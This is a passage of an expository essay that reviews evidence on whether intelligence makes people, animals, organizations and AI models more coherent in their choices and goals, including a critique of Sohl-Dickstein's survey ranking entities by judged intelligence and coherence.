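Dohmen and Gerasimou mainly wanted to find out whether people become more consistent with practice alone. Participants never learned the result of a lottery during the rounds, so they couldn't learn which choices paid off. They saw the 15 menus in the same order in the first and last rounds, and in random order in between.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
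| All 15 decisions fit one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| All 15 decisions also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| At least one failure to rank three lotteries without a circle or gap | 25% | 12% |
| Chose a lottery that was worse in every respect | 7% | 3% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The expected-utility row is a harder test. It requires, among other things, that a person who prefers lottery B1 to lottery B2 also prefer a coin flip between B1 and nothing to a coin flip between B2 and nothing, because the coin adds the same chance of nothing to both. Participants found this condition harder to learn. In the first round 32 per cent broke it, and in the last round 25 per cent still did, a drop that could be due to chance.

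The share of fully consistent people rose by more than 20 percentage points during the session, although nobody's intelligence changed. Dohmen and Gerasimou estimate that practice over the five rounds made about as much difference as answering two more of the four verbal questions correctly. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing agents by their consistency, since a very able person new to a task may choose less consistently than an average person who has done it many times.

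Cognitive ability seemed to help people learn to choose consistently. Of those who were inconsistent at first, 78 had become consistent by the last round and 117 had not. Those who became consistent answered an average of 10.1 of the 16 questions correctly, only slightly more than the others' average of 9.3.

The participants may have learned what they wanted, or they may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to save effort. The researchers later asked people who had reversed a choice between two lotteries which one they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen last. About 71 per cent named their latest choice and about 26 per cent their first. This suggests that later choices reflected real preferences, but people may simply have remembered their recent answers better. Either explanation could also account for the participants' faster decisions.

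Practice did not change how many people put off choosing. Participants could click "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end of the session, for a fee of 0.50 if that menu was the one that counted. In every round, 15 or 16 per cent of people did this at least once. They did it most often when choosing between two lotteries with awkward probabilities such as 62.5 per cent, and 20 people did so all five times. Dohmen and Gerasimou thought that some of these people had lasting gaps in their preferences, like the person who can't decide between nursing and teaching. The simpler explanation is that working out the answer took more effort than it was worth, since these two lotteries also had the lowest average payoff.

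### Noise or preference

A person may make inconsistent choices because they have no stable ranking of the options, or because they have one but misread a number or click in the wrong place. The Afriat index is calculated from the choices alone, so it cannot show which of these is the cause.

Offering people the same menus repeatedly helps to distinguish circular preferences from choices that vary between occasions. Someone who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as the academic did with the three contracts, should make the same circular choices every time. A quarter of Dohmen and Gerasimou's 308 participants violated transitivity in the first round, but none made choices that formed a strict circle of this kind across all five rounds. The menus were not designed to elicit circular choices, so people with stable circular preferences may exist, but the inconsistency in this experiment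 was mostly people choosing differently from one round to the next.

Some of this variation may not be a mistake. A person who likes two lotteries equally has no reason to choose the same one every time. When Dohmen and Gerasimou counted only strict preferences, 11 per cent of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions. Allowing for indifference between some lotteries raised the figure to 26 per cent. But if every reversal were explained as indifference, no one would ever be found inconsistent. Indifference also cannot explain why anyone chose a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of nothing over one that differed only in having a 10 per cent chance of nothing and a better chance of winning 10.

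The same problem affects research on whether intelligence changes what people want. Besides testing consistency, Burks and colleagues found that truckers with better cognitive skills were more patient and more willing to take calculated risks. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice*, a later study of shoppers, reports that these skills were numeracy, planning and non-verbal IQ. It adds that trainees who had more of them were also more likely to complete the training, whose cost they had to repay if they dropped out. One could conclude that intelligent people have different goals, or at least a different attitude to risk.

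Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion came from mistakes. When people choose between a safe option and a risky one in each row of a list, random choices pull the result towards the middle of the list. For example, someone who truly prefers the safe option in three of ten rows, but makes half their choices by flipping a coin, will take the safe option four times on average and look more cautious than they are. If they truly prefer the safe option in seven rows, the same coin flips will lead them to take it six times on average and look bolder than they are.

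If people with lower test scores make more random choices, the first list will make them look more averse to risk than people with high scores, and the second list less averse, even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Andersson and colleagues tested this on a large sample of the Danish public. They could make the correlation between ability and risk aversion negative or positive by changing the lists. When they estimated each person's preferences and tendency to make mistakes separately, they found no significant link between ability and risk aversion. The published version, *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2016), concluded that ability is related to random decision making rather than to risk preferences.

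The Danish result suggests that all the correlations in the table may arise because more able people make fewer mistakes when acting on whatever preferences they have. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about whether greater ability gives people simpler or more unified aims. Intelligence could still affect preferences, since the result concerns risk and not patience, and a failure to find a link does not prove that none exists.

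This also limits what the experiments can show about agents much more capable than people. The Afriat index cannot go above 1, and almost a quarter of the Dutch participants had no violations, so a machine that made none would get the same score as they did.

### Consistency in one task and unity of goals

Someone who chooses consistently in one experiment may not do so in another. The Dutch panel allows a rare check on this, because 624 of Choi and colleagues' participants had also taken part in a different experiment on risk, by the economist Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and others. That team estimated how often each person chose at random instead of following their preferences. The correlation between this measure and Choi and colleagues' GARP measure was only 0.18. Both measures contain error, and they don't measure quite the same thing, since von Gaudecker's team assumed a particular form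 of utility function and GARP does not. But both experiments asked the same people to take risks with small sums of money on a screen, so the correlation should have been higher if consistency were one strong general trait.

Ordinary shopping would be a more natural but less demanding test. Choi and colleagues cite a study of grocery purchases in which Federico Echenique and others used the money-pump measure and could not reject the hypothesis that shoppers are rational. Choi and colleagues add that such data may be too weak to reveal violations. Supermarket prices often move little and a household makes a limited number of purchases, so its weekly budgets may seldom overlap in the way the test needs, and a family could pass without much thought.

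Even perfect consistency in all these tests would not show that a person has unified goals, because the experimenters supply the goal. Both accounts in the Dutch experiment pay out in money, so participants only decide how much risk to take to get more of it. They do not have to weigh money against other goals, such as caring for a sick parent or keeping a promise to a friend.

Scoring how people spend their time over a whole year would not settle the question either. The teacher who sings, gardens and sits on the town council could score 1, while a man who cares only about winning a seat on that council might score 0.8 because he misjudges how long each street takes to canvass and keeps changing his route.

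## Reasoning biases, moral judgments and personal goals

Psychologists have tested people's reasoning on a much wider range of problems than dividing points between two accounts. They design many of these to reveal a bias, a tendency to err in a particular direction. If cognitive ability made people more coherent in general, people who score higher on cognitive tests should be less prone to most biases.

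In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Stanovich and West found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, they found that more able people tended to avoid four other biases. The table gives a simple example of each of these four and of several that showed no correlation.

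| Bias | Example | Weaker in more able people? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Accepting an operation that 90 per cent survive, but refusing one that kills 10 per cent | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Anchoring | Guessing a higher price for a house after hearing an unrelated high number | No |
| Conjunction effect | Thinking that someone is more likely to be a librarian who writes poetry than to be a librarian | No |
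| Myside bias | Finding more arguments for one's own opinion than against it | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 winning ticket in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guessing "red" for 70 per cent of draws because 70 per cent of the cards are red | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Matching bias | Testing a rule about vowels and even numbers by turning over only the cards that show them | Yes |

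If 70 per cent of draws are red and the rest are black, probability matching means guessing red 70 per cent of the time and black otherwise. This is a mistake because it is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing red is right 70 per cent of the time.

Only some of these biases have much to do with the coherence of choices or goals. Anchoring and the conjunction effect concern what people believe. The sunk-cost effect can undermine a person's own goals, as when the viewer who wanted an enjoyable evening gives up the rest of it because they have already paid for the ticket. The certainty effect, also on the uncorrelated list, directly violates expected utility theory. For example, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first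 with every probability divided by four, so a person who maximizes expected utility would choose the same amount in both.

Even where ability helps, it helps only modestly. In *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Stanovich's research group reported correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on problems in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. The lower end is close to the correlations in the economists' choice experiments.

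### Seeing one version or both

A framing effect can disappear when the same person sees both versions of a problem. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless a government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. An experimenter can instead describe the first programme as one in which 600 people will die, and the second as one with a three in four chance that all 800 will die. The programmes are the same, but people choose the second one much more often when the experimenter describes them in terms of deaths.

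If 100 people read the version about lives saved and another 100 read the one about deaths, no individual contradicts themselves. The experimenter can tell that the wording made a difference only by comparing the two groups. A clever participant has no more reason than anyone else to suspect that others are reading a different version. If the same 100 people read both versions, a clever participant can notice that saving 200 out of 800 people means that 600 die, and give the same answer both times.

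Stanovich and West proposed a framework for predicting when intelligence would help. A person must notice that their first response might be wrong, know a better rule, and hold back the first response long enough to apply it. Intelligence is most useful for the last two steps. A person comparing 8 tickets in 100 with 1 in 10 can see all the numbers they need, whereas a person who reads only one description of a disease sees nothing that needs correcting.

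Showing people both versions tests whether they can make their answers agree when they see a possible conflict, while showing each person one version tests whether they have an opinion that would stay the same if the wording changed. Outside experiments, people often encounter only one version. A patient, for example, usually hears one doctor describe an operation once. Greater ability may therefore help people fix the inconsistencies they notice without making their initial judgments much more consistent.

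Myside bias seems particularly unaffected by intelligence. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed research that measured it in many ways and found that it had very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.

Most of the participants in this research were university students, a weakness it shares with the laboratory choice experiments. A forum discussion, *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, includes the objection that the students came from the upper half of people who take the SAT, an American university admissions test. The upper half of a bell curve has only about 60 per cent of the spread of the whole curve, which is enough to shrink a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.25. The correlations may therefore be higher in the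 general public, but the narrower spread can't explain why, among similar students, ability was related to denominator neglect and not to framing.

Another weakness is that a single problem is a poor measure of a person, who may avoid a bias by luck. Latent-variable studies reduce the role of luck by giving each person several tests of each ability and estimating what the tests have in common. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) took this approach and found that the two overlapped considerably but were clearly distinct, and that only some of the rationality tests seemed to measure a shared ability. Intelligence therefore probably does more to prevent bias than the correlations for single problems suggest. But if the rationality tests don't all measure one ability, a single score can't describe how rational a person is.

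### Why people might be less consistent than animals

In another 2013 paper, Stanovich suggested that people are sometimes inconsistent because their minds are complex. Many experiments show people breaking the axioms, or rules, that choices must obey to fit a utility function, while animals seem mostly to obey them. Stanovich did not find this paradoxical, and he gave three reasons for thinking that the axioms are easier for simpler minds to follow.

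People's choices can look inconsistent even when their goals are steady. One reason is that people respond to context. A guest may decline the last slice of cake on a plate but take a slice if there are two. An economist who recorded only "cake" and "no cake" would see a reversal, but the guest has a steady preference for cake and for not looking greedy. Another reason is that people care about what things symbolize. A widow might refuse to sell her wedding ring for $1,000, although she would not pay $200 for an identical one.

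The third reason, which Stanovich called the strong evaluator struggle, is that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also wish she didn't want one, so she might throw away a full packet one day and buy another the next.

According to a forum post, *New paper from Keith Stanovich (one of my favorite cognitive scientists)*, Stanovich argues that people break the axioms partly because they are rational in other ways. This is most convincing for the guest and the widow. Their choices look inconsistent only because the observer has described the options too coarsely, and they waste nothing by making them. The smoker, however, does undo her own work. More struggles like hers in more complex minds would support Sohl-Dickstein's view that intelligence brings self-sabotage, but Stanovich compares humans with other species, so his argument doesn't show that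 the most intelligent humans struggle with themselves more than other humans do.

### Monkeys that trade

The best-known experiments on this subject in other primates gave a mixed result. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught tufted capuchin monkeys to exchange metal discs for food. In each trial, a monkey could hand a disc to either of two experimenters, who offered different foods or different amounts.

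In a test of choice consistency, three monkeys each had 12 discs to spend on pieces of apple and pieces of another food they liked about as much, either grapes or gelatin. Each piece cost one disc. The experimenters then doubled the amount of apple a disc bought and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before.

Suppose a monkey has 12 discs and buys six pieces of apple and six of gelatin at one disc each. Then the price of apple falls to half a disc and the budget to nine discs, which is exactly enough for the same purchase. If the monkey now bought four pieces of apple and seven of gelatin, it would violate GARP, the consistency condition for budget choices, because it could have bought that combination for 11 discs before and chose something else. To satisfy GARP, the monkey has to buy at least as much apple as before.

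| Monkey | Pieces of apple before | Pieces of apple after | Share of discs spent on apple before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 5.6 | 13.8 | 47% | 69% |
| NN | 5.0 | 12.8 | 42% | 64% |
| AG | 6.1 | 9.0 | 51% | 50% |

All three monkeys passed, but the test was easy. A monkey that ignored prices and gave half its discs to each experimenter would also have passed, because it would have bought six pieces of apple before and nine or ten after. AG may have done this. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked whether the monkeys had changed how they spent their discs. FL and NN had, so they at least noticed the prices. The monkeys' results are much weaker evidence of consistency than a person's 25 choices from overlapping budgets.

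The monkeys did worse when the researchers changed how they presented the food. One monkey, AG, had become unresponsive, so the researchers replaced it with three others, bringing the total to five. They ran three experiments using only apple.

| Experiment | First experimenter | Second experimenter | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows one piece, gives one | Shows two, gives one or two with equal chance | 13% |
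| 2 | Shows one piece, gives one or two with equal chance | Shows two, gives one or two with equal chance | 71% |
| 3 | Shows one piece, gives one | Shows two, always gives one | 79% |

The first experiment showed that the monkeys could recognize a better gamble. In the second, both experimenters gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who sometimes added a piece to the one who sometimes took a piece away. In the third, they preferred an experimenter who gave exactly what he showed to one who always gave less. Chen and colleagues concluded that capuchins, like people, judge an outcome against what they expected and mind a loss more than they like an equal gain. They based the second claim on the finding that the certain loss in the third experiment put the monkeys off more than the combination of a possible loss and a possible gain in the second.

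A monkey that cares only about how much apple it eats has no reason to prefer either experimenter in the last two experiments. One could reply that it was reasonable for the monkeys to dislike people who took food away from them, just as it is for the guest to dislike looking greedy. If so, context matters to monkeys too, and Stanovich's first reason separates them from humans less clearly than it might seem to. Other experimenters have found context-dependent violations of rational choice even in honeybees and gray jays.

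Rats and pigeons fit Stanovich's account better. In earlier experiments by the economist John Kagel and others, their choices mostly satisfied GARP after a price change. Their choices between gambles also mostly followed expected utility theory, with systematic exceptions that differed from those of people and capuchins. More sophisticated animals therefore seem less consistent, but Chen and colleagues pointed out that rats and pigeons could do only simple tasks, such as choosing between levers, which were unlikely to produce framing effects.

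Symbols can also make an animal's behaviour more consistent with what it wants. Monkeys and apes usually fail at a game in which they must reach for the smaller of two treats to get the larger one. Many succeed when they can point to a symbol for the treat instead, and the capuchins had no such trouble when they traded discs for treats. Stanovich is probably right that symbols give people new things to care about, but in these experiments they also helped the animals resist an impulse that kept them from getting what they wanted.

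Studies of children also cast doubt on the idea that these biases depend on intellectual sophistication. Chen and colleagues cite one experiment in which children aged 7 to 11 seldom violated GARP, and another that found the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, in children as young as five. The effect did not diminish with age up to university. People become much better at reasoning between those ages, so the effect should have declined somewhat if ability removed it.

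### Moral judgments of professional philosophers

One might expect moral philosophers to do better, because much of their work is comparing cases and looking for principles that fit their judgments. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers read two cases changed their judgments.

One pair came from the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Participants rated how good or bad each action was. The table shows how many gave the two actions the same rating.

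| Participants | Read Switch first | Read Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tend to judge it wrong, and then judge Switch more harshly to match. People who read Switch first tend to approve of it, but still do not approve of pushing someone. A philosopher may have a good reason to treat the cases alike or differently, but no plausible moral principle makes the answer depend on which case came first.

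The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of the double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. In a blog post on the same experiment, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reported that 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to push opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel thought that philosophical skill in such cases may consist mainly in finding principles to justify judgments that come from elsewhere.

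A commenter objected that choosing principles to fit one's judgments about cases is a proper method in ethics, at least for philosophers who think particular judgments come first. Schwitzgebel replied that the judgments depended on something the philosophers would not accept as a reason. This seems a fair answer if the effect on principles is real.

The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), casts some doubt on that. It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new questionnaire had different cases alongside the trolley problem, which may have affected the result.

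Order affected judgments about the cases themselves as strongly as before. Across all participants, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when Switch came second. Half of the participants were told to think carefully and consider other versions of each case, and had to wait before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it.

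The same study included the framing problem about lives saved and lost, and a version about a nuclear accident. Each participant saw one problem with each wording. The table gives the share who chose the gamble in the first problem they saw.

| Participants | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Academics in other subjects | 83% | 43% |

When the same wording appeared in the second problem, after a problem with the opposite wording, the answers were closer to 50 per cent. Seeing both wordings reduced the effect, as one would expect. This may be because some people wanted to be consistent with their first answer, which the wording had already influenced, rather than because they had worked out what they really preferred.

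Schwitzgebel and Cushman also considered whether the participants had read the problem differently. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. That reading makes it sensible to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. But the wording would mean the same thing wherever it appeared in the questionnaire, so Mandel's reading does not explain why the answers changed in the second problem.

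*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), a later study with results slightly more favorable to philosophers, tested five kinds of framing on expert moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall, with no statistically significant difference between them. The strongest effect in both came from the problem about lives saved and lost. In another case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five he would save instead of the one he would kill, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. In a discussion of the study, Wiegmann conceded that this result would not survive a correction for the number of effects tested, though he expected it to hold up.

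These studies are about training more than intelligence, since the comparison groups in the 2015 study also had graduate degrees and were probably well above average in cognitive ability. But the large effects in both groups show that high ability and long practice in argument are not enough to make judgments stable. The studies also measured moral judgments, which are different from personal goals. For example, a philosopher's opinion of the Switch case might depend on what she read a minute earlier, even if she has worked towards the same book for ten years.

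### Patience and changes of mind

People can undermine their goals over time by giving up a larger benefit later for a smaller one now. Economists and psychologists measure this with choices such as $50 today or $100 in a year. The more a person prefers the earlier payment, the more steeply they discount the future. In *Delay discounting and intelligence* (2008), the psychologists Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined the results of many discounting studies and found that more intelligent people tended to discount less steeply. The relationship was modest, as are most relationships between cognitive ability and the choices people make.

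Someone can be very impatient and still be consistent, meaning that they do not change their mind as time passes. Suppose the value a person places on a payment halves with every 15 days of delay. They would take $50 now over $100 in 20 days, because the $100 is worth only about $40 to them today. If both payments were 60 days further away, both values would shrink by the same proportion, so they would still choose the $50.

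Someone else may discount hyperbolically, valuing an amount A after a delay of t days at A/(1 + kt), where k measures how steeply they discount. If k is 0.1, the two choices look like this.

| Choice | Value of $50 | Value of $100 | Preferred payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 now or $100 in 20 days | 50 | 33.3 | $50 |
| $50 in 60 days or $100 in 80 days | 7.1 | 11.1 | $100 |

This person plans to wait for the $100, then changes their mind when the $50 becomes available. The same pattern could lead someone to sign up for a savings plan and cancel it on payday. An experiment that measures only how steeply people discount cannot distinguish this person from someone who is consistently impatient. Shamosh and Gray's result is therefore direct evidence about patience but only indirect evidence about self-undermining behaviour. It is still one of the more encouraging findings for the idea that ability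 makes people more coherent, because most long-term projects require people to pass up smaller rewards.

### How connected people's political opinions are

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He found that it was fairly easy to guess a US congressional candidate's view on one domestic policy from their view on another, but this was much less true of ordinary citizens. Many citizens also gave different answers when interviewers asked them the same questions two years later.

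Later researchers have mostly agreed that politically informed people have more connected opinions, but have disagreed about how disorganized everyone else's opinions are. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that single survey questions are unreliable, and that people's opinions look much more stable when researchers average their answers to several questions on the same subject. The choice experiments have a similar problem, since a careless click can look like an unstable preference.

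Even if constraint were measured perfectly, it would be an odd kind of coherence. A voter who favours both lower taxes and looser gun laws may have derived both views from a belief in personal liberty, or may have learned from a party that the two go together. Another voter may have thought hard about each issue and reached an unusual combination of views that fits her values better than the usual one. Converse's method would give the first voter a higher score in either case. His comparison also concerns political knowledge and involvement, which are only loosely related to intelligence. A brilliant chemist who never follows the news could have disconnected opinions about trade and policing.

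### Conflict among a person's own goals

Research on personal strivings bears more directly on whether a person's goals are unified. A striving is something a person typically tries to do, such as making new friends or keeping the house tidy. In *Conflict Among Personal Strivings* (1988), the psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King asked students to list their strivings and rate whether success in each would help or harm the others. Students with more conflict reported more negative moods and more physical complaints. They also tended to think a lot about their conflicting strivings but act on them less.

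This measures whether a person's goals conflict, which is not quite the same as whether they serve one purpose. The teacher with four unrelated activities might report little conflict, while a politician whose only aim is to win elections might report a lot, because he wants to please both pig farmers and neighbors who object to the smell.

Emmons and King studied how conflict between goals relates to well-being, but not how it relates to intelligence. Their study therefore doesn't show whether more intelligent people have fewer conflicting goals, and measuring people's patience or how connected their political opinions are can't settle this either. This is a serious gap, because the disagreement about intelligence and coherence is mostly about goals.

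A direct test would have the same people take an intelligence test and list their strivings. However, more intelligent people might list more strivings, giving them more pairs that could conflict. They might also notice conflicts that other people miss. To separate having conflicts from noticing them, researchers could ask participants to keep diaries for several months and count how often they abandoned or undid something they had set out to do.

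## The survey that ranked people, animals, organizations and AI models

Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists to rank agents as different as a person, an oak tree and the US Congress on one scale. Choice experiments and questionnaires about personal goals cannot make such comparisons. He published the results in 2023 with his hot mess theory. They are evidence of judged coherence, or how coherent human raters say an entity is, and its actual behaviour may be more or less coherent than the raters believe.

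### How the survey worked

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists by email or chat. All knew him personally and had a doctorate or were working towards one. All had done research in neuroscience or machine learning, and most had done both. They filled 15 roles, because the person who listed the organisms also sorted the entities by intelligence.

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| List well-known machine learning models of diverse capability | 1 |
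| List diverse non-human organisms | 1 |
| List well-known humans of diverse intelligence | 1 |
| List diverse institutions, such as companies, governments and non-profits | 1 |
| Sort all 60 entities by intelligence | 5 |
| Sort all 60 entities by coherence | 6 |

The intelligence raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" without considering how well it used its intelligence. The coherence raters answered the three-part question about a utility function, consistent goals and self-undermining behaviour, although its parts can have different answers. The coherence raters were to judge AI models by their behaviour on the tasks people use them for and ignore their behaviour during training.

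Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions to limit how much opinions about AI risk could shape the result. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he used other people's lists of entities so that he could not choose ones that suited it. He also shuffled the starting order for each rater. No one rated both intelligence and coherence, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about how the two are related.

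He then averaged each entity's ranks. If the five intelligence raters ranked an entity 9th, 10th, 12th, 14th and 15th, for example, its average rank was 12. The list of humans also included some fictional characters. Before anyone sorted the entities, he and the person who wrote the list had agreed to analyse these characters separately. The characters' rankings were mostly noise. Some raters placed them among real people, some grouped them with organizations, and others gave them the lowest possible intelligence.

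### Results

Entities with a higher average rank for intelligence tended to have a lower average rank for coherence. This held among living creatures (people and other organisms together), among organizations and among AI models. One reader described the relationship as strong for creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations.

When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the entities together, coherence tended to fall as judged intelligence rose within each category, but the categories did not share a single trend line. AI models were rated far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. He thought evolution might explain this, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He also noted that evolution does not always favour coherence. For example, a peacock's tail helps one male compete with other males but makes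 the species as a whole less fit.

The gap between AI models and animals may be due largely to how the raters judged intelligence. A critic who examined the published data noticed that the AI models ranked lower in intelligence, on average, than everything else on the list, including the oak tree and the ant. Only two of the five raters put GPT-3, a language model that could already write passable essays, above the oak tree. If the raters had placed the AI models near humans in intelligence and kept their coherence ranks the same, most of the gap would have disappeared, because Sohl-Dickstein described the models as roughly as incoherent as humans.

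Organizations were also hard to rank. At least one rater put every organization above every individual human, because organizations are made of humans and the rater did not know how else to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein was open to the idea that organizations really are more intelligent or more coherent than people, perhaps because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal, but a rule of thumb like this rater's could produce the same chart.

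The trends within each category do not depend on comparisons between categories, because for those charts Sohl-Dickstein used only an entity's position relative to others of its own kind. The same six people judged coherence in all three categories, so any peculiarity in how they understood the question would have affected all three. The shared trend is therefore not the replication that some readers took it to be. No independent group appears to have repeated the survey, although the data and code are public.

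### Averages of raters who disagree

The five intelligence raters produced similar orderings, even across categories. The six coherence raters often produced orderings very different from one another's, and Sohl-Dickstein wrote that this should make people suspicious of what the question was measuring. He still thought the trend was robust because it was larger than the standard errors, which estimate how far each average would shift with a different set of similar raters.

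The average rankings can show a clear trend even when the raters disagree a lot. Suppose three of the six coherence raters ranked everything in exactly the reverse order of intelligence, while the other three used standards unrelated to intelligence or to one another. The correlation with intelligence would be −1 for each of the first three raters and about zero for the others. For the average of all six rankings, it would still be about −0.87, because the three unrelated rankings would largely cancel out while the three reversed ones reinforced each other.

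The chart would then look like strong evidence that scientists consider intelligent entities incoherent, even though only half of the scientists do. A larger survey of the same kind would make the averages more precise, but it would not resolve the raters' disagreement about what coherence is.

### Simple, varied and puzzling behaviour

Raters may have given high coherence ranks to whatever was easiest to describe. A ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimizing its potential energy, even though the first wall will stop it. Commenters on the survey suggested that raters might think of an oak tree in a similar way. A thirsty rat can learn to press a lever that releases water. A tree can't learn to use one, so it is much worse at finding new ways to get what it needs. But a short description covers nearly everything a tree does, so a rater who looks for a simple aim may rank the tree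 as more coherent than the rat.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has one fixed objective, to win the game, and uses a great deal of computation to pursue it. If coherence meant unity of goals, AlphaGo should rank near the top of any list. One critic read the survey as ranking it below a linear image classifier, about the simplest program that can sort pictures into categories. If the raters did rank them this way, they were probably responding to simplicity. They may also have had no idea how to answer, since it is hard to say what goal an image classifier has, let alone whether it pursues that goal consistently.

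Another suggestion was that more intelligent entities live in more varied environments, so people see them behave in more varied ways and mistake this for incoherence. The entities' environments do not fit this explanation very well. Amoebas live almost everywhere that humans do and in many places that humans don't. Ants live across most of the world, while sloths live in the trees of a few kinds of forest. Small, old image models probably run on more kinds of device than larger and better ones.

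Variety of behaviour is a better explanation than variety of environment. A human has far more possible actions than an amoeba, and so has more ways to choose badly. One commenter compared a person who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open to a thermostat in the same room. Both waste heat, but the person looks disorganized because only the person could have closed the window. The person's mistake is real, and on this account Sohl-Dickstein would be partly right, because cleverer agents would have less relative coherence even if they still did more than simpler ones. The commenter thought this mattered most when comparing very different agents, such as different species, and was less sure that it applied when comparing two people or two companies.

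Sohl-Dickstein himself raised another possibility, that people cannot follow the plans of intelligent entities. Perhaps a crow is as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand less of what it does. For example, a crow that moves its hidden food because another crow was watching looks indecisive to anyone who didn't notice the other crow.

This explanation is less convincing for humans. The raters were human, and should understand a person's reasons for taking a job or moving house much better than a crow's reasons for what it does. If puzzlement were the main cause of low coherence ranks, humans should have ranked above most animals, but an ordinary person would be near the bottom of the living creatures. Raters may instead have ranked humans low because they know a great deal about people's broken resolutions and family quarrels, and very little about the mistakes of ants. An ant that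 follows a misplaced scent trail can walk in circles, which is clearly self-defeating, but few people have seen it happen.

Each of these explanations could account for part of the result. The survey cannot separate them, because every coherence rater got the same instructions and gave only one ranking.

### The humans on the list

The trend among living creatures could come entirely from differences between species. The person who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone considered unusually stupid, so the list ran only from roughly median to high intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein kept the names private, except that of Elon Musk, to encourage honest rankings.

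He also did not publish a chart of the humans alone. The critic who noticed the low ranks of the AI models looked at the humans separately and thought they gave the hypothesis little support. There can be a strong trend across all living creatures even if there is none among humans. Suppose a survey ranks five animals and five people. The animals take the five lowest places for intelligence and the five highest for coherence, and the people take the rest. Even if the two rankings were uncorrelated within each group, the correlation across all ten would be −0.76.

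The lack of a trend among humans is also weak evidence. Leaving out the lower half of the range makes any correlation harder to see, as it does in studies of university students, and six people's opinions of a few celebrities are imprecise. The raters presumably knew most of these celebrities from the news rather than from working with them. So the survey provides almost no evidence on whether more intelligent people have more coherent goals. The choice experiments, which found a weak positive relationship between ability and choice consistency, are much better evidence about differences between people, although they don't measure how unified people's goals are.

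### How choosing famous entities can create a correlation

Even perfect raters could find a false trend if the entities on the list were unusual. One commenter thought this was an obvious problem for the organizations. People tend to think of notable organizations, and an organization might become notable by being intelligent, by being coherent, or by having some of both, so one with neither would seldom come to mind.

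In a simple hypothetical example, every organization has a score between 0 and 1 for intelligence and another for coherence. All scores are equally likely, and the two are independent. A list includes only the organizations whose two scores add up to more than 1. An organization that scores 0.2 for intelligence needs more than 0.8 for coherence to be included, while one that scores 0.9 needs only more than 0.1.

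| Intelligence | Coherence needed to be listed | Average coherence of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | More than 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | More than 0.1 | 0.55 |

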